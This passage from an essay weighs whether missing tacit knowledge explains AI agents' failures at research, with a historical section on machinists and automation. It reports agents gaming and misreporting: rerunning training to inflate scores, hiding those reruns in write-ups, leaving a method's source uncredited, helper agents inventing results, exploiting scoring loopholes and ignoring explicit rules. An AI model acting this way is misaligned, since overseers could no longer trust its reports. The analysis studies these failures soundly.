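These figures don't show that AI developers' understanding of their own research made it easier to automate, because the companies have other advantages that could produce the same results. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, emphasises early access to new models and large budgets for running them. At $2,400 a day, a median OpenAI researcher would use $600,000 of computing over 250 working days. Spending on agents jumped in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model changed researchers' habits within weeks, while their knowledge of the work stayed the same.

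OpenAI's breakdown by task also suggests that agents' success depends on more than familiarity. Agents succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that serves the company's models and 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, though its staff presumably know how to do both about equally well. Familiarity may have raised both rates, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Comparing teams within one company rules out some rival explanations, because the teams share an employer and probably many of the same tools. OpenAI said in September that its researchers' use of agents was growing faster than that of its other teams. The insider argument predicts this pattern, but it could also arise simply because agents are better at coding than at sales or recruitment. Growing use also doesn't show that the agents are succeeding at the work.

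Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Much of what those teams passed on would have been relational tacit knowledge, such as which error message can be ignored on which cluster. Agents now seem to supply a good part of it. They are unlikely to have learned it from public text, but they could have found it in the company's code, logs and old messages, or worked it out by trial and error. The company's advantage may therefore come from owning these records much more than from what its researchers could say about their work.

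Comparing programming with spreadsheet work that is just as easy to check would be a fairer test, but only if both had the same models and budgets. Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions across the sciences for *How scientists use Claude* (2026), but outside scientists don't have the company's unreleased models. An AI company could run the test internally by giving its finance department the same agents, computing budget and engineers as its researchers, then recording how many hours each group spent specifying tasks and correcting the agents before they worked unaided.

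## When AI agents fail at whole research projects, is missing tacit knowledge the cause?

An AI agent that can do many four-hour tasks may still be unable to do a project that takes people months. In 2026 two groups outside the AI companies gave agents whole research projects, from the first idea to the finished write-up. In both tests the agents got their code and experiments to run, but their results were much worse than those human researchers had achieved on the same problems.

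Anyone who thinks research skill is tacit would expect AI agents to fail at whole research projects. But the agents could also have failed because they judged badly when to drop an idea, spent their effort on making weak results look good, or were tested unfairly. The cause matters because a company can try to write down missing know-how, but more notes won't help an agent that ignores the ones it already has.

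### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI built around one recent invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a technique for post-training, the later stages of training that make a language model good at particular tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may receive only a bad score. With SDPO, the model also sees feedback such as an error message, uses it to work out how it should have answered, and trains itself to answer that way without the feedback.

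Owen and Bye needed agents that had never seen the SDPO paper. They used Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet and asked each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for about 16 days.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's gain, it achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

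Both agents claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless technique more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose scores vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the technique's true level on average, which is as large as Sol's real gain in the ten-point example.

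The agents' transcripts show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques did little or were based on existing work.

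Misreporting doesn't explain why the agents failed to find a good technique, although the reruns used computing time they could have spent on other ideas. Ignorance doesn't explain the misreporting either. Although researchers often learn to distrust small gains by being fooled by one, which might be called tacit knowledge, these agents could state the problem in words and went ahead anyway.

### With the paper in hand

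By the time Owen and Bye finished, both companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised its details, so they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the paper's score.

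Owen and Bye reasonably conclude that carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck, since the paper should have closed the gap if the agents had lacked only the idea. The result is similar to the case of the TEA laser, which nobody in Collins's sample managed to build from written sources alone. Perhaps the SDPO paper also leaves out something its authors never thought to mention.

But an agent can fail to carry out a published idea for reasons other than missing tacit knowledge. Fable 5.1 abandoned a technique that others had already shown to work. When such a technique fails, the likely cause is a bug or a badly chosen setting, and a patient researcher would look for it before giving up. Fable 5.1 could have stopped because of poor judgement about when to give up, even if the paper included every necessary detail.

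The agent may also have had too little information. PaperRepro could fill gaps in a paper using code from related papers, but an agent with one paper and no internet access can't.

The original score may also be hard for anyone to match. Researchers tend to publish a method once it works well, often after long tuning, so a competent outside researcher with the same paper and 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall short. Giving outside researchers the same task would test this. If they matched the original score and the agents didn't, the agents would be missing something that trained researchers have. If the researchers also fell short, the paper or the compute budget would be the more likely cause.

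Even the first outcome would not prove that agents fail for lack of tacit knowledge, because trained researchers may just make fewer mistakes. Collins could point to the capacitor, a detail that successful builders knew and the circuit diagram left out. The equivalent evidence here would be an unpublished detail that SDPO's inventors know and that lets an agent match their score once the agent is told about it.

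### Two questions with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers so that the agents could not have memorised the papers. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' answers. They call this a shadow evaluation.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether the personas that language models develop, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's adjustable numbers. The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as a hospital's patient data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new patients differ from earlier ones. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen,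 but not when the differences are harmless, without knowing which of the new predictions are correct.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, web access, a GPU budget and $3,000 to spend on running the model. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

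The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and overcoming every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. In the alarm project, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The agent worked out the cause from the machines themselves, though people often learn this sort of thing from a colleague.

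The agents did not lack initial ideas either. Both sets of graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested these ideas. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper claiming that no signal inside the model could do better than methods that ignore the model's workings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

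Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after that, although each had days left. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

### Criticism the agents could read

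The graders complained mainly about choices that seem to depend on tacit knowledge. They said the agents relied on artificial or hand-picked data and drew conclusions the evidence couldn't support. How much data will convince other researchers depends on their community's standards, and Collins would call knowledge of those standards collective tacit knowledge.

However, the agents had received much of this criticism in writing. Kirgis and colleagues had given them an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and told them to use several outside reviewing tools. The AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. It complained, as the human grader later did, that the agent had hand-picked the traits in the persona study, and called them "the friendliest possible case". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of collecting better data or starting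 again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool.

The AI reviews didn't identify which faults were fatal. They listed the worst problems alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. An experienced researcher can often tell which objection is fatal, perhaps without being able to explain how. This is the best evidence in any of these tests that the agents lack tacit knowledge, but it suggests a much narrower gap than a general ignorance of how to do research. The evidence also comes from only two papers, both bad. The AI reviewer never saw a good one, so it might have rejected any paper.

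Missing tacit knowledge doesn't explain some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents explicit page limits and rules about how long to explore. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers ran over the page limit. On a long project, agent software condenses older material to make room in the model's context, and instructions can lose their effect in the process. A researcher's advice on when to abandon an idea could be lost in the same way, even if she had written it down clearly.

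The agents' use of their budgets is harder to classify. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the first attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too weak and it contributed nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are bad at estimating what an agent can do in an hour because they learn from text by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. If so, researchers couldn't supply the missing knowledge by describing their own habits, since they have never worked at that speed.

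Misreporting played little part in these projects. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a paper look better, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Agents inflated results in InnovationEval but not in these projects, perhaps because InnovationEval gave them a number to raise, while Kirgis and colleagues gave them a paper to write.

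The agents' scores are better supported than any explanation for them. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but they found faults that other readers can check in the published material. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, but the co-authors couldn't agree on whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into an early belief. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their interpretation.

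The assignment may also have caused one of the failures. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have led the alarm agent to claim that the problem had no solution.

### Projects on which agents did better than people

In other tests, agents have beaten experienced researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of a language model, including deception, flattery, and obeying requests that trick a model into breaking its rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, aiming to raise the model's scores on several safety tests while largely preserving its general ability.

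The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. They also worked on a safety test that the researchers had held back, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Results that came from lucky reruns would be unlikely to hold up on so many new tests.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could propose a method, see how it scored and try again, while the researchers designed "one-shot" methods. Using only the agents' best methods for the comparison also favoured them.

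Another result bears more directly on tacit knowledge. The agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. If they had lacked human know-how, those ideas should have helped at least a little. The result shows that agents could succeed at this task without the researchers' ideas or their unstated knowledge. It doesn't show that the unstated knowledge would be useless, because written ideas don't convey it.

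Whether a computer can score agents' work doesn't fully explain when they succeed. That explanation fits Kirgis and colleagues' study, but InnovationEval's agents fell short even though they, like the alignment agents, had scores to guide them and worked on post-training. InnovationEval set a much higher bar, since its agents had to compete with a published invention, while the alignment agents had to beat what a researcher could devise in one working day. An agent could do better than a day of expert work and still do worse than a successful research project, whatever the reason. InnovationEval's agents also started from a strong technique, so there may have been less left to improve.

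### Thousands of cheap attempts

The time and computing power each attempt takes also matter. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a public competition that it also used for recruiting. According to Developments Today's *A contest built to test more than models*, competitors had to train the best small language model they could in ten minutes on eight GPUs, and the model and its training code together could take up no more than 16 megabytes. Everyone used the same dataset and measure of success. More than 1,000 people took part over eight weeks.

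Weco's agent Aiden set seven of the 47 official records in OpenAI's competition, more than any human competitor. It worked on its own for 22 days, according to PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research*, which summarises the builder's account. Weco has an interest in making the result look good, and someone at Weco had to design the agent. But OpenAI set the rules and the measure, so the records are better evidence than a company's private test.

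A full-length training run in Parameter Golf uses about 1.3 GPU-hours, so the 3,000 GPU-hours that each InnovationEval agent received would be enough for 2,250 runs. If a post-training experiment instead occupied eight GPUs for a day, the same allocation would be enough for about 15. An agent with poor judgement can still succeed if it is wrong in most of 2,250 attempts, as Karpathy's tuning agent was in most of its 700, but with only 15 attempts it has to choose its experiments well.

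Aiden also had access to a great deal of human know-how, because it and its human competitors built on each other's entries. By sharing code, the competitors passed on relational knowledge without having to explain it.

This may have made the entries more alike. *Codex CLI for ML Research* (2026), a personal blog post, says that many submissions made with agents were small variations on the leading ones. But new ideas did appear in the contest. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights, among other ideas, the first accepted record to make good use of recurrent layers, which a model runs more than once.

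*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines the novelty of 252 agent solutions to tasks of this type, taking the best of three attempts by each model at each task. In 111 of them, the agent had combined several known improvements with a standard approach. After manual review, only three counted as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more often exploiting a loophole in the scoring than using a valid new approach.

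There is no human figure to compare with the three out of 252, and much human research also consists of combining known techniques. An agent rewarded only for its score has little reason to try something original when stacking known improvements works. The low figure could therefore reflect the task as much as any inability to tell which new ideas are promising.

The alignment result has a similar limit. Tests for flattery and deception already existed, so somebody had already decided what to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too fuzzy to supervise easily. On those parts, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice.

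### Can an agent pick up know-how as it goes?

A new employee also lacks a laboratory's unwritten knowledge, but acquires it over weeks of making mistakes and being corrected. An agent that could do the same would need less explanation at the start. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little evidence of such learning in Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game that models played repeatedly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, leading models did not improve over 30 games, even when they could keep notes on what they had learned.

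A board game is very different from AI research, and agents did benefit from practice when PRAXIS found their mistakes and chose which lessons to show them. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to do this themselves. They ran many experiments and received many reviews, but didn't use them to improve their plan. If this is typical, part of what looks like missing tacit knowledge is a failure to learn on the job. Writing down more of what researchers know would help an agent with its first project, but the agent still wouldn't learn from that project for the next one.

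### What outsiders can't test

Outside testers can't give an agent a company's internal tools, old experiment logs or records of failed ideas. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, by itself. The Decoder reports that a researcher used what the company called a "fairly under-specified prompt" to ask Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running properly.

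A vague instruction can be enough if the company's files contain the details. Sol could look for settings that OpenAI's researchers had worked out for other models, but it had no such history to consult in InnovationEval. Tests by outsiders may therefore underestimate what agents can do inside an AI company, especially where the work depends on relational knowledge.

The two tasks were also very different. OpenAI asked Sol to apply an existing procedure to a new model, while Epoch AI asked it to invent one. Sol's work on Luna therefore doesn't show that internal records would have let the InnovationEval agents succeed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much help Sol had. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna.

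Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. If the same limits applied when Owen and Bye tested it, some of its failures came from a restriction that Anthropic can remove for its own staff.

InnovationEval used one target invention and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, so an unusually hard choice could have distorted either result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test. Five models attempted 25 machine learning research challenges, with 12 hours for each and the freedom to design their own experiments and measures, and all five fell short of the target. How much this adds to the evidence depends on how demanding the target was. It isn't clear that newer models have solved the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six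 models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different remedy, and researchers have tried a rough version of most of them.

| Possible cause | What should help | Closest attempt so far |
|---|---|---|
| Untold know-how | The original researchers' notes, code and failed attempts | Fable 5 received the SDPO paper and still fell short |
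| Poor judgement about when to stop | A person who decides when to drop an idea or start again | AI reviewers criticised the drafts, but the agents only added caveats |
| Misreported results | Someone else checks every result | Epoch AI discounted the reruns, which left the techniques as weak as before |
| Limits of the test | Different models, budgets and graders | A second model failed at the alarm project in similar ways |

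Poor judgement about when to stop or start again fits the details best. It explains why Fable 5.1 gave up on a working method and why the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study stuck with failing papers even though they still had time and money. It also explains why agents do well when each attempt takes so few resources that a bad one hardly matters.

But this explanation overlaps with the tacit knowledge one, because knowing when to give up is part of research taste. An agent could lack that judgement because nobody has told it the relevant facts, such as how often a good method fails at first, or because it can't apply facts it already has. Notes would help in the first case, but in the second the company would need to train the model differently or leave the decision to a person.

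A larger shadow evaluation could separate these cases. One group of agents would get only the research question. A second would also get the original team's notes, code and records of failed attempts, with the final answer removed. A third would get only the question, but one of the original researchers would read its progress reports and could reply only "continue", "drop this" or "start again". Human researchers from outside the team would attempt the same questions with the same time and computing power.

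If the notes made a large difference, missing tacit knowledge would be a major cause of the agents' failures. If the three short commands helped more, the agents' main weakness would be judging when to change course. If the outside researchers did no better than the agents, the time limit or the grading would be the first thing to examine.

Running the models in all three groups on 20 questions would cost at most $180,000 plus GPUs, based on the $3,000 per agent that Kirgis and colleagues budgeted. Grading would be harder to arrange, because it takes days of work by people who already know the question well. They would also have to grade the 60 papers from the agents and 20 from the outside researchers without knowing which was which.

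## Will researchers hand over what they know, and will it stay current?

An AI company that wants its researchers' notes and corrections needs the researchers to cooperate, and workers have often had good reasons to keep what they know from an employer. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", complained around 1900 of "systematic soldiering", his term for factory workers deliberately working more slowly than they could. He knew the practice firsthand, having worked in a machine shop before he became a manager.

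Noble (1979) writes in *Social choice in machine design* that workers held back because they wanted some time to themselves, feared layoffs if they ran out of work, and expected the company to cut the rate for any job they did too quickly. Suppose a machinist earns 10 cents a part and makes 30 parts a day, for $3. He finds a better way to hold the metal and could now make 60, for $6. If the company notices and cuts the rate to 5 cents, he will have to make twice as many parts to earn the same $3, so he is better off keeping the method to himself.

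Taylor wanted managers to collect what machinists knew, turn it into rules, and tell each worker exactly how to do each job. His metal-cutting experiments alone lasted 26 years. By Noble's account, he only partly succeeded. Nobody had produced a complete science of metal cutting. When the sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s, the workers still set their own pace. One morning the superintendent demanded 25 or 30 parts by eleven o'clock, and a colleague assured Roy that the superintendent wouldn't get them.

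### Two ways to automate a machinist

Soon afterwards, engineers found two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts to shape. General Electric and a few smaller firms developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then replayed the tape to make identical parts. The skill still came from the machinist, so the company needed a machinist for every new part.

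*Numerical control* started from the engineer's drawing instead. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and a laboratory at MIT demonstrated the first such machine in 1952. Few of the MIT engineers had done any machining, but they thought they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill in a program. They soon discovered that writing the programs was the hardest part of the project.

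Record-playback was as accurate as numerical control and needed no computer, yet it quickly disappeared. Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took control of the work away from machinists. One person who saw General Electric's record-playback system asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control put management in charge. General Electric had begun the project soon after the biggest strike in its history, which machinists had led.

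Noble concedes that managers had other reasons. The Air Force wanted parts with complicated curves, often in hard-to-machine metals, that neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could produce. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and clamps that each job required. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959 and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories.

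Noble expanded the argument into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, gave a purely economic explanation in a letter to The New York Review of Books that December. He wrote that a special machine pays for itself on very large batches and skilled handwork on very small ones, but numerical control suits batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, which small workshops make all the time. He had never seen a workshop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge of it, and he thought the machinist's job became more skilled as a result.

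Kuttner also claimed small workshops had about 90% of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines in 1983. Fallows found Noble's history impressive but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

The subsidy and the Air Force's requirements would probably have favoured numerical control even if managers had trusted their machinists completely. Noble's better evidence for his view is what managers did once they had the machines. At a plant in Connecticut, he asked two managers why the operators couldn't write the simpler programs themselves. They replied that operators would need to know how to set cutting speeds and read the programming language. Noble pointed out that the operators already did both, and one of the managers then admitted that management didn't want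 operators to write the programs. In an experiment at another plant, workers ran their own section without foremen and got some training in programming. Morale improved and the section scrapped fewer parts, but the company ended the experiment after a few years, when the union wanted to extend it.

### Colleagues turned into files

Office workers faced a version of this problem in 2026. In March, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill, a free program he had written in about four hours. A user uploads a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and other documents, and the program produces instruction files that let an AI agent imitate how that person works and writes. Zhou told a Chinese news outlet that he wanted to spare people repetitive work, the South China Morning Post reports, but the project alarmed young workers who already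 feared for their jobs. More than a dozen spin-offs followed, including one for imitating a boss, according to The World of Chinese.

*AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026), from the Chinese state news site ECNS, describes a gaming media company in Shandong that used an agent modelled on a former employee, with his consent. The agent answered routine questions and prepared spreadsheets and slides, though a source at the company said it was not as smart as he was. Unnamed industry insiders told the site that some employers now require staff to "submit skills". People who write the most detailed and thoughtful reports provide the most material for such an agent, so they may make themselves the easiest to replace.

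Some workers responded as Taylor's machinists had. Within a week of colleague.skill's success, someone released a program that rewrites a worker's documents so that they remain correct but lose everything useful, while the worker keeps the original. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that the program attracted more than four million views. That figure doesn't show how many people used it, and nobody has shown that many people handed in sabotaged files. But an employer would find it hard to spot a sabotaged file by reading it, because even experts who are trying to help leave out most of their decisions, so an honest file could have similar gaps. The employer would have to give the file to an agent and see whether the agent's work improved.

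Caixin Global also mentions a software engineer at a cloud-computing provider in Seattle whose team had put its experience into skill files for reviewing code. This is closer to what an AI company would want, and engineers have a reason to cooperate, since the files save them from repeating the same comments.

### What AI researchers stand to gain and lose

AI researchers have more reason than machinists to cooperate. Many joined their company because they want AI to do research. A researcher who writes a good instruction file can also use it herself right away. She keeps that benefit unless her manager responds by expecting twice as many results, which would be like cutting a machinist's piece rate.

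She probably also owns shares in the company, but they give her little financial reason to write down what she knows. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and she owns 0.001% of it, or $10 million. If a week spent writing up her methods raises the company's value by $50 million, her shares gain $500. If 1,000 colleagues each do the same, her shares gain $500,000. She therefore has good reason to want everyone to share what they know, even though she gains very little from her own write-up.

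A researcher may also lose standing by writing down what she knows. If she is the only one who understands a cluster's faults, colleagues consult her, managers try to keep her, and a rival may offer her more money to leave. Once her knowledge is in a file, the company can use it without her. Shares don't compensate her for that loss, but a company could do so by promoting and crediting people whose files other teams use.

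No one seems to have measured how often AI researchers withhold what they know. Neglect is probably more common than deliberate withholding, since the researchers Owen interviewed often treated documentation as an afterthought. OpenAI's staff have handed more and more of their work to agents, which suggests that they don't mind giving up tasks, but researchers can delegate debugging without ever explaining how they choose projects.

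A company can also collect know-how without asking for it, because researchers' sessions with coding agents record their instructions and corrections. This resembles record-playback, but the worker has less protection. A tape could reproduce only one part, so the company had to go back to the machinist for the next one. A model trained on a researcher's corrections may be able to handle cases she has never seen. Researchers who came to see their corrections as a threat could fix an agent's mistakes by hand without explaining the fix. They could also object openly, as Meta's employees did when the company began to record their screens.

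### New work for people, or for AI

Even if researchers share everything they know, some of it will soon be out of date. DEC had to keep rewriting XCON's rules as its products changed, and AI companies replace their models and clusters at least as quickly. Agents can update some files themselves, but they can't add knowledge that nobody has yet.

Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" model, in which AI takes over some research tasks but people repeatedly find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it. People's job keeps growing in this model, whereas under Amdahl's law they are left with the parts of the old job that resist automation.

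In the opposing model, AI learns the new work too. Toner and colleagues describe a version in which AI does a growing share of research, and each improvement makes the next bottleneck easier to overcome. In this version, the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, while people's involvement in the research and their understanding of it fall towards zero. Toner and colleagues also describe a "fizzle", in which AI still takes over more of the research, but the returns are too small to sustain the acceleration, so capabilities level off early.

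A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose researchers do 40 kinds of task that agents can't do. Each year agents learn a fraction *a* of these, and the research creates *n* new kinds that only people can do. The number of kinds left to people eventually settles at

*n* / *a*

If people have 40 tasks, agents learn a quarter of them each year and 10 new ones appear, the number stays at 40. If agents learn half each year, it falls to 30, then 25, and settles at 20. But faster research may also create new tasks faster, and if 20 appear each year, the number settles at 40. The expanding pie therefore only requires new tasks to keep appearing as fast as agents learn the old ones, even if no task is permanently beyond AI.

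*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives a reason to expect that few new tasks will reach people. Paleka argues that models will take over more of a company's decisions partly by imitating staff and partly by reinforcement learning on tasks no person has done. If all new tasks went straight to agents, *n* would be zero, and at a learning rate of one half the list would shrink from 40 to 20, then 10, then 5.

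In the past, automating part of a job has mostly led to new work for people. FORTRAN took over most of the coding that programmers did in 1955, and programmers went on to write far more ambitious programs. But no one could retrain a compiler to design those programs, whereas companies retrain their agents all the time. Recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents have taken on more kinds of task, but its researchers also have work that hardly existed a few years ago, such as directing many agents at once and reviewing what they produce.

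### Skills that nobody practises

If the expanding pie model is right, a company will continue to need a supply of skilled people. Today's senior researchers learned largely by running experiments and fixing them when they failed, and agents are now taking over that work.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi described an extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who used computer models but had to judge when to trust them, because the models were only approximate. The designers had developed this judgement by comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests, which the United States had stopped in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing stopped and no new generation learned the craft, the knowledge could die out even though the documents survived. Nuclear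 weapons would then be, in a sense, uninvented. Other people could reinvent them, but only by redoing much of the work.

They also pointed to the countries that built the bomb after the United States. These countries knew it was possible, and some had detailed information from spies or former colleagues, yet they still had to solve many problems themselves. This is only indirect evidence of tacit knowledge, because a country also needs factories and nuclear material, which take years to produce.

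A later episode supports part of the argument. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the people who had run it had left. When a new team got the process working, the product was faulty. The team eventually found that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

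An AI company has one advantage over a weapons laboratory in that it can keep old code, logs and models indefinitely. A stored model keeps its skills, whereas researchers forget things and retire. But those skills stay fixed, so the model is most useful for problems like the ones it learned from.

Ordinary skills can apparently fade within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. When doctors worked without the tool, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

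*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed short tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code. The trial measured what people learned in about an hour, so it can't show how skilled they would be after a year.

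Juniors may also get fewer chances to learn. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers' employment held up. Higher interest rates and a hiring boom during the pandemic may account for part of this. The figures cover all kinds of software companies, and comparable figures for junior AI researchers don't seem to exist.

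### A company whose juniors no longer run experiments

Suppose an AI company stops having its junior researchers run experiments by hand in 2026. By 2031, many of its senior researchers have left, and the company adopts a new training method whose loss curves look nothing like the old ones. Someone then has to work out which of the new curves indicate a problem.

If the expanding pie model is right, research now slows down, because the agents learned from the old curves and the people who have to interpret the new ones have never traced a failed run to its cause. The pay of the remaining senior researchers rises, and the company starts teaching juniors to do by hand what agents have done for years. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the company would probably notice the loss late, because everything would go smoothly until something unfamiliar happened, and its archive of old logs would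 be of limited help.

If AI learns the new work too, the agents run a few hundred small experiments and work out the new curves themselves, so the loss of human skill hardly slows the company down. But when the agents report that a strange-looking run is healthy, nobody on the staff can tell whether they are right.

Juniors may also become skilled in a different way. A junior who once ran five experiments a month might now direct agents through 50, and see the results of ten times as many choices. If research taste comes mainly from examples, as Nanda suggests, she could develop it sooner than her seniors did. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that she would be worse at finding out why an experiment failed, unless she made a habit of asking. If she can't tell whether the cause was a bad idea or a bug, she will draw the wrong conclusion from many of those 50 results.

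Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether companies lay off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists, which could mean they expect to automate engineering soon but not science. They warn that this sign may come late, because agents could sideline staff before hiring patterns change. Cuts in junior hiring would also fit both models at first. The models differ more about senior researchers, whose skills should become scarcer and more valuable if the pie keeps expanding. In that case, the fewer juniors a company trains, the more its senior researchers have to gain by keeping what they know to themselves.
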